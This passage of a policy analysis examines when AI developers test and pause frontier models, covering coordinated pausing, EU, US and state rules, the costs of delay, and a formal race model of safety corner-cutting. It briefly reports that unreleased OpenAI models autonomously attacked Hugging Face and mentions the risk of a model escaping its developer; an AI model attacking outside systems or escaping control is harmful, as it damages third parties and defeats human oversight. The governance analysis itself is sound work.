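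The delay will do little to slow AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. As with waiting periods, the effect is small mainly because other research continues and the postponed run can use any improvements.

Under the simple formula for waiting periods, losing two to three days when researchers work an extra 42 days without the new model implies that the model would have made their research about 5% to 8% faster. If it would have made them 50% faster, the loss would be 14 days. The AI Futures model includes much more than this formula, but in both cases the length of the delay matters less than how much the missing model would have contributed.

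Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the delay slows development, but Amodei also wanted the time for security and alignment work. The six weeks could be very valuable if that work prevents the theft of the next model's weights or lets staff fix a training flaw before it affects the whole run. Their value will depend on what Anthropic has improved by January.

### Pausing together

If a company pauses alone, its competitors may still build the same dangerous ability. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme to avoid this problem.

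1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects its weights, investigates why it failed, and makes it safer.
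5. Companies resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme takes effect in response to a specific test result. It could also make companies more willing to test thoroughly, because a company that reports a danger would fall less far behind its competitors if they had to stop too.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper does not specify how dangerous the capabilities must be. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that it misses dangerous models.

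False alarms make the balance harder, because each one stops the whole group. Suppose five companies each test four models a year, and a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. A company that pauses only for its own results would pause for a false alarm about once every five years. Under the coordinated scheme, it would do so about once a year. Requiring a second test by a different organisation before the other companies stop would reduce the number of unnecessary pauses, but would also give a real danger more time to spread.

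The scheme also needs a definition of a "similar" model. The paper suggests comparing design, size, training data or computing power, but sets no thresholds for similarity. In Astra's case, OpenAI's public warning on August 7 would have served as a notification under step 3. Other companies would then have had to decide which of their models were close enough to Astra in hacking ability, while OpenAI itself was still unsure how capable Astra was. A company that wanted to continue could have argued that its own model was different.

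Enforcement could range from public pressure to law. In one version of the scheme, companies pause voluntarily, and in another they agree among themselves to pause. In a third, several companies use the same auditor, whose contracts require all of them to pause if one model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. Companies could also protect whistleblowers or let outsiders inspect documents and attend meetings. None of these measures can restrict access to weights a developer has already published, so the paper advises participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

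The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay new AI models could look like such a limit, even if its aim is safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could ease some of the concerns by passing on test results, so that the companies don't have to deal with one another directly. A legal duty to pause would reduce the problem further, because each company would be following the law rather than a private agreement.

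The events of 2026 increased support for coordination but did not produce a mechanism for it. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told her that the summer's pauses were a good first step but too ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify.

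### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original promise to pause was conditional and applied only to Anthropic. When the company dropped the promise in February 2026, it argued that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless rival are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous model. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company builds it first and 15% if the rival does.

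| What happens | Chance that the careful company is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company carries on | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10.0% |
| It takes a long pause alone | 20% | 1% | 15% | 12.2% |
| It takes a short pause alone | 48% | 4% | 15% | 9.7% |
| It takes a long pause, and the rival becomes more careful | 20% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |

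A long pause makes the company's own model much safer but increases the overall risk, as Anthropic fears, though it can help if it persuades others to take more care. A short pause slightly reduces the overall risk because the company hardly loses its place. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a delay of a few weeks. Its conduct in 2026 fits that reading, since it delayed training at least twice without a promise requiring it to.

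Amodei believes that companies influence one another through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible company's practices, partly to attract staff. He says this works best when the responsible company is in the lead, which gives it a reason to avoid long pauses. But competitors that copy good practices might also copy a pause. OpenAI's halt in August is some evidence that a company will stop work without a joint agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

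The argument against dropping the promise is that it constrains a company when stopping is expensive. A company can set a threshold calmly before it has paid for a training run or announced a product. Once an alarming result arrives, its managers have strong reasons to reinterpret the test or lower the standard. A public promise makes that harder and lets employees, customers and governments see when the company has broken its word. A voluntary delay doesn't provide this check, because the company can choose when to delay, for how long and why.

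Anthropic's recent delays don't fully answer this objection. Incidents prompted the summer halt, and the company chose the November delay before the run had started. Neither shows what the company would do if a nearly finished model failed a test while a competitor was about to release a similar one. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but outsiders cannot tell which test result would trigger that commitment.

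Häggström and others reject the assumption that a careful company must keep up. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. He therefore accepts part of Anthropic's argument, but he wants to try a pause first.

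Lifland also doubts that thresholds are the right trigger. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over which models to block, though he still wants governments to have the power to block them. A cap avoids those disputes because it applies before anyone has to interpret a test. But it applies whether a company's results are reassuring or alarming, so companies have less reason to test well unless a bad result has consequences of its own.

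## What do laws and governments require, and by when?

A company can relax its own promises, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but it cannot change the law. In the European Union, developers have legal duties before training starts, though at that stage they must submit a notice rather than run a test. Laws in California and New York mostly cover what developers publish around release. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with companies.

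### Notice before training in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains this threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Suppose a 12-week run starts on April 1, 2027, on 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. It passes the threshold of 10^25 calculations on the third day, but the company knew how large the run would be when it reserved the chips. If it settled the plan on March 1, its notice is due by March 15, before training starts. If the two weeks ran only from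 the crossing, the notice would be due in the third week of training. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, cites such planning as a reason for early notice.

In the notice, the developer must show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer does not have to include test results, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but not how dangerous it is likely to be.

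The Act separately requires developers to evaluate these models, test them with adversarial attacks, and reduce risks from their "development, the placing on the market, or the use", according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The clearest deadline is in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), which states that developers must evaluate a model before it first goes on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties start earlier, when pretraining begins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

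The Act's requirements are less clear for a model that never leaves the company. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the law excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Commission says the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. These interpretations are compatible for a model that its developer later sells in Europe. But a company that kept a model for its own research could argue that the Act never applied. This gap is serious because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

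The rules also leave a gap for improvements to existing models. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission never counts further training by the original developer as creating a new model, so it does not require a new notice. An outside firm that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. DeepSeek greatly improved its model with reinforcement learning that used less than 4% of the original computing power, so an outside firm could make a comparable improvement and stay far below the limit.

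These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

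The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some software for screening job applicants. It did not change the notice rule for frontier models or delay the Commission's power to enforce the duties of their developers.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives few dates for testing. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed it. They use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties some other way.

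| Stage | What a signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of training | Approve a safety framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market |
| During development | Run lighter tests, such as automated ones | At trigger points the company chooses and justifies |
| Before market placement | Complete a full risk assessment | Before the model reaches the market |
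| At market placement | Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model | The same day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| After market placement | Update the report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| After a serious incident | Send an initial report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The company that gave notice on March 15 would have until April 12, 11 days after training began, to approve its framework. This doesn't affect a company that already has a framework, but a newcomer could start training before deciding how to test its model.

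Companies can set their trigger points by time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, which is sensible for quick checks on a checkpoint. Worrying results may call for a deeper assessment. But a company can set triggers so far apart that the first test comes late in training. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

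The Code also requires each signatory to estimate, in its framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. A signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further. As written, this is the Code's strongest rule about timing, because it can stop a run before anything has gone wrong. Its weakness is that the signatory judges the risks by criteria it wrote itself. The rule also depends on risks being foreseeable, and Astra was hard to foresee from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on AISI's hardest network.

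An appendix to the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for evaluators to work on most risks and methods. This is not a minimum, so a company that allows three days does not automatically break the Code. However, the company's report must describe the resources it gave evaluators, so the AI Office can ask why three days were enough.

A signatory must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or an early search finds nobody qualified. For the search, the Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search and then the tests each took 20 business days, a company would need to start eight weeks before the tests were due to finish. Outside testers have had short windows, which suggests that developers rarely plan this way.

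A company can release a model on the day it delivers its report to the AI Office, without waiting for officials to read or approve it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full results three weeks after release, provided its interim report explains why it judged the risks acceptable. But if a company deliberately makes a change that undermines the original case for safety, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market.

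### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which the run in the example would reach on its 29th day. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

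SB 53 also covers internal use. A company must describe in its framework how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state can learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does. But the law does not specify how long before internal use the company must test, and a summary may arrive weeks after staff have started using the model.

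The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue. SB 53's fine would hardly influence when such a company releases a model, though a public finding that the company had broken the law might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is much like California's law. Developers must publish their safety policies and report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

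In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. He argues that transparency was the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but that governments now need binding rules. California's proposed SB 27 would go further by restricting how developers use new models in their own research. However, a bipartisan draft bill released in June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

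### Agreements and requests in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements are voluntary and give the government access to models before release, according to EY, an accounting and consulting firm.

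President Trump then signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask the government to decide whether the framework covers a model still in development. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

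The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, not when the public does. If those partners have it for four weeks before general release, government testing could begin 58 days before the public launch. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) instead describes the finished framework as allowing tests up to 30 days before public release, which would give officials much less time to act before outsiders have the model. A full 30 days has about as many working days as the EU's Code suggests, but the order makes 30 days the maximum, and its benchmarks cover only hacking.

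The order also rules out using this framework to create compulsory licences or advance approval for developing or releasing models. About three weeks later, after talks with OpenAI, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. This came close to advance approval. Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

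Officials can act quickly this way, and a staged release is a reasonable response to a model that might help hackers. But developers can't plan for such a request. This one came shortly before the release, and no statute sets when officials must decide or how a company can challenge them. A published rule would let developers finish the relevant tests in time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30-day period.

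On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed a White House accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits and board oversight could make a company's test results harder to ignore, but neither ensures that the results arrive before a particular decision. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. That would be an opportunity to add deadlines.

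### The Seoul commitments and disclosure before training

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024 also agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. They promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal trade secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

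These promises cover the decision to start a training run, but companies face no penalty for breaking them, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide how much assessment is enough.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes a way to make the promises easier to check. Before a frontier run, a company would disclose

- when the run will start and end, how much computing power it will use, and where the chips are and who owns them
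- what kinds of data it will use, including any biological sequences
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold
- how it will monitor the model during training and protect the weights
- who will test the model, with what support and for how long

Outsiders could check these items against one another. In the example, 100,000 chips running for 12 weeks would do about 2.9 × 10^26 calculations. If the company had reported 10^26, an official could ask what the chips would be doing for the other two thirds of the time. Outside testers would also know that training was due to end on June 24 and could keep staff available. After release, anyone could check whether the testers had received the time the company promised.

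Belfield considers three objections. Providing this information might be a burden, but a company planning a training run already has nearly all of it. Security details could help an attacker, and details of costs or launch dates could help a competitor. He suggests sharing those details only with the government or another trusted body, which also avoids the antitrust problem of rivals exchanging plans directly.

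These are good answers for dates, chips and testers. The expected level of capability is harder, because it is the most useful item and the easiest to understate. An official can check a claim about chips against a data centre's electricity supply, but nobody can check a capability forecast until the model exists. Telling only the government also prevents the public from seeing whether officials acted on the information.

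In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on large training runs, which is part of Belfield's list, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's notice rule now covers only a small part of the list.

### The earliest decision each rule reaches

| Rule | Earliest decision it reaches | What it requires at that point | Force |
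|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Starting training | A risk assessment, "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Starting training | A notice about the model's size | Law, with fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Continuing development | Lighter tests and a judgement that risks are acceptable | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Extensive internal use | A review process described in the framework | Law, with fines up to $1 million per violation |
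| New York's RAISE Act | Release | Published safety information | Law from January 2027, with fines up to $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners | Government access for up to 30 days | Voluntary |
| CAISI agreements | Release | Government access | Voluntary |
| White House accord | None specified | Controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

None of these rules requires a test result before a training run starts. The Code comes closest, since a signatory that can foresee an unacceptable risk must deal with it before continuing.

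### Should a developer need a test result before it starts training?

The case for such a rule depends on how little is lost by changing course at that point. In the earlier worked example, 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and each of those causes 40 units of harm. Suppose that tests on the previous model are poor, giving a warning before only 30 of the dangerous runs and also before 90 safe ones. If the developer responds to each warning by postponing the run until it has better protection, and each delay is as bad as 2 units of harm, the 120 delays are as bad as 240 units and prevent up to 1,200. The rule is worthwhile as long as each delay is as bad as less than 10 units of harm, or less than 5 if the extra protection prevents only half the harm.

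A legal requirement would also bind competitors, so a careful developer would not be the only one to wait. It would give every company a reason to keep its tests hard enough to measure its latest model, because a company can't base a forecast on a test where that model scores 100%.

The main argument against the rule is that the model does not exist yet, so it cannot be tested. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed a test based on AISI's hardest network, and a regulator that treated that pass as permission to train Astra would have given false reassurance. Making companies wait for official approval could also push the cost of a delay above 10, especially if the regulator had few staff and many false alarms to examine.

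Lawmakers would also have to define a training run. OpenAI's large reinforcement learning run in August was for future versions of Astra, an existing model. A rule for "new models" might not have covered it, particularly under the EU's view that further training by the same developer never creates a new model. The rule would have to cover any large stage of training.

Amodei argues that early laws risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers. He now wants compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block or reverse releases, similar to how aircraft are regulated. He warns against going beyond that too soon. However, his approach puts the tests before deployment, which is too late to guard against the theft or escape of a model still inside the company. By November he also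 wanted the law to require a risk assessment at the start of training.

The objections are strong against a rule that no training run may start without a passing score. They are much weaker against requiring developers to file recent results from their best existing model, a forecast for the next one, and a security plan in case the forecast is too low. The results would have to be recent because, at AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks, a model tested six months ago could complete tasks only about 40% as long as a current model can. This filing requirement would have made OpenAI explain before training Astra how it would protect a model that turned out to be Critical, instead of moving its experiments to safer systems after the alarm.

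## Why is testing so often late or short?

No law in force in the EU or the United States sets how long a developer must test a model before release. The length of testing therefore depends mostly on how much a delay would hurt the company and on whether anyone inside it can insist on one.

### What a week costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to the stock market filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Customers keep paying for existing models when a new one is late, so a delay loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs about $130 million, and 20 working days of outside testing would cost about $520 million if nothing else happened in that time. The 10% is a guess and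 could easily be too low, since revenue had grown 47% in one quarter.

Anthropic can afford such sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand in October, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company's share offering raised another $81 billion in November. OpenAI is less able to. An article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites figures from investors that put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion, a loss of nearly $950 million a week. Those figures came out as OpenAI was explaining its August training pause, when some shareholders were already disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

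A halt can also waste money by leaving chips idle. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about $385 million a week, on computing power rented at short notice. If a halt left a tenth of that unused, it would waste about $38 million a week. The company has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as running over two decades. Spread evenly, that is roughly $860 million a week, which Anthropic must pay whether or not a model passes its tests.

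But the waste is smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing costs significantly more than computing bought under long contracts, and a company that pays such a premium is presumably short of chips. If it halted a training run, it could use the chips to serve customers, or rent fewer chips. Idle capacity is a better argument against an unexpected halt, which leaves thousands of chips with nothing ready to run, than against a test planned months ahead.

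Safeguards also take up capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, but the figure varies a good deal between workloads. If the company had no spare chips, a 12-week job consisting entirely of monitored inference would take 14.4 weeks, though most jobs would lose less time. OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it will reduce the company's margins.

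### Short leads and quick successors

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead, and 20 working days of outside testing use up almost a third. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called his own six-week delay "very substantial".

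The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying a release by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company's knowledge hardly falls behind. But customers compare products, and the company's product still reaches them six weeks late. A delay can therefore set a company back further in the market than it postpones dangerous capabilities.

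New models also follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks of Mythos 5.1. The release calendar described earlier, which gives outside testers 20 working days, needs seven weeks between the near-final checkpoint and the launch. On a ten-week cycle, that leaves three weeks to finish the next model. To keep both the cycle and the testing, a company has to develop one model while testing another, which it can do if it has enough testers.

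Investors watch these intervals closely. In September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter it ahead of its share offering, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and some prospective investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position. One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision, as it should, but OpenAI's launch had raised the question of when to release it.

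Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Critics told National Public Radio that a stock market listing would test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

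The first public test came on November 30, eleven days after trading began, when Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

One morning's trading is very little evidence that investors reward caution. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and could explain some of the rise. Investors may also have already known about the delay. The prospectus had disclosed that the company put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights, which sounds like the same delay. Still, the rise counts against the belief that shareholders will always punish a company for waiting, at least when the company is rich, growing fast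 and delaying a model that nobody has yet seen.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically why competitors cut corners. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The most skilful team usually wins if μ is large, but if μ is small, the outcome depends mostly on who takes the biggest risks.

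The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so the gain from the cut is e × s / μ for each unit of safety it gives up. The loss is 1/n, because the lower safety matters only if the team wins. The two balance at

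s = μ / (n × e)

or at s = 1 if this comes to more than 1. Each additional rival makes the teams less careful, since a team that seldom wins has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

If each team knows its own ability but not the others', it chooses

s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1))

again up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows it is weak takes greater risks to make up for it.

If everyone's ability is public, only the two strongest teams matter. Call the gap between them g. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s by choosing a safety level just below s − g. It then gets about s − g, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It will hold back only if the leader's safety is no higher than

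s = g / e

so that is what the leader chooses. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a completely hostile rival accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front. If the enmity were half as great, it would accept 40%.

The table gives the average chance of disaster from these formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
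| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every column. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' abilities. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has much more to gain from a small cut in safety than a team that can't tell whether it is ahead. The ordering of the last two columns is less robust. With μ = 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own ability and 42% when everything is public.

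### How well does it fit?

The basic trade-off applies to AI companies, because testing, monitoring and security all take time or computing power, and the leading companies are close together. They also know roughly where their rivals stand, because outsiders compare new models within days of release. Their situation is therefore closest to the last column, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The result also supports Belfield's suggestion that companies tell a government, rather than one another, how capable they expect their next model to be.

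The model assumes a single race with a single winner, which looks wrong so far. The lead in AI has changed hands several times. According to The Straits Times, investors expect this to continue as new generations of AI arrive, and some doubted that Astra would do Anthropic much harm because large customers take so long to change suppliers. A company that can lose one round and win the next has much less reason to gamble, which means a lower e.

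Companies' behaviour depends, though, on what they believe. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic treats AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Managers who expect the next lead to be permanent will act as they do in the model, even if they are wrong.

Two other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, which gives even the most reckless team some reason to be careful. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on an outsider. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to test to find out, and the model doesn't cover how a team behaves when it can also choose how thoroughly to test.

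### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that good practice spreads. In his later essay, he says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and thinks this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

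In terms of the race model, safety would then earn something as well as costing speed. Suppose that each team gets an extra reward of b × s, whoever wins. When no team knows anyone's ability, the balance becomes

s = μ × (1/n + b) / e

For five completely hostile teams with μ = 2, a reward worth a tenth of the value of winning (b = 0.1) raises safety from 0.4 to 0.6, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. Amodei's argument can therefore matter even if the reward is small.

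Some evidence supports the effect. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, though on narrower terms. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers its "top" woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to candidates.

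Another problem is that people can reward only the practices they can see. Companies announce embedded evaluators, so a recruit can mention them. But many companies never publish how long their testers had, so hardly any recruit could say that one company gave its testers twelve days and another gave them five. The race to the top is therefore probably weaker for the length of testing than for more visible practices.

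OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but under this policy a careless competitor could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

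### Who can hold back a release?

Testers seldom decide when a model comes out. At OpenAI, under the same framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. A board committee oversees them, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

Anthropic's managers are unusually well protected from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses the majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the company to release a model early. But a board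 meets too seldom to decide whether to delay a launch for a test that is running three days late, so that decision falls to managers who are responsible for delivering the launch.

Employees have more incentive to stay quiet than to ask for more testing time. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, as in the earlier worked example. An employee who asks for more time on every model will turn out to have been unnecessarily cautious nine times out of ten, and colleagues will remember the missed launch dates. An employee who never asks will look right just as often, and the one serious mistake may not come to light for months, by which time it will be hard to tell who was responsible.

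### Too few testers, and tests that are too easy

A shortage of skilled staff makes deadlines tighter, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing cycle. Nolan reports that by November 2026 the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The size of the move suggests that the company had too few people on this work before. Not all of the transferred staff will run evaluations, and those who do will need time to learn.

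Outside testers have the same difficulty. Anthropic released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and METR had ten business days with each. If testing a model properly takes 36 person-weeks, a team of 12 can finish in three weeks. If a second model arrives in the same week, the team needs six weeks to test both, or it has to do half as much testing on each. Longer access would not help much without more testers.

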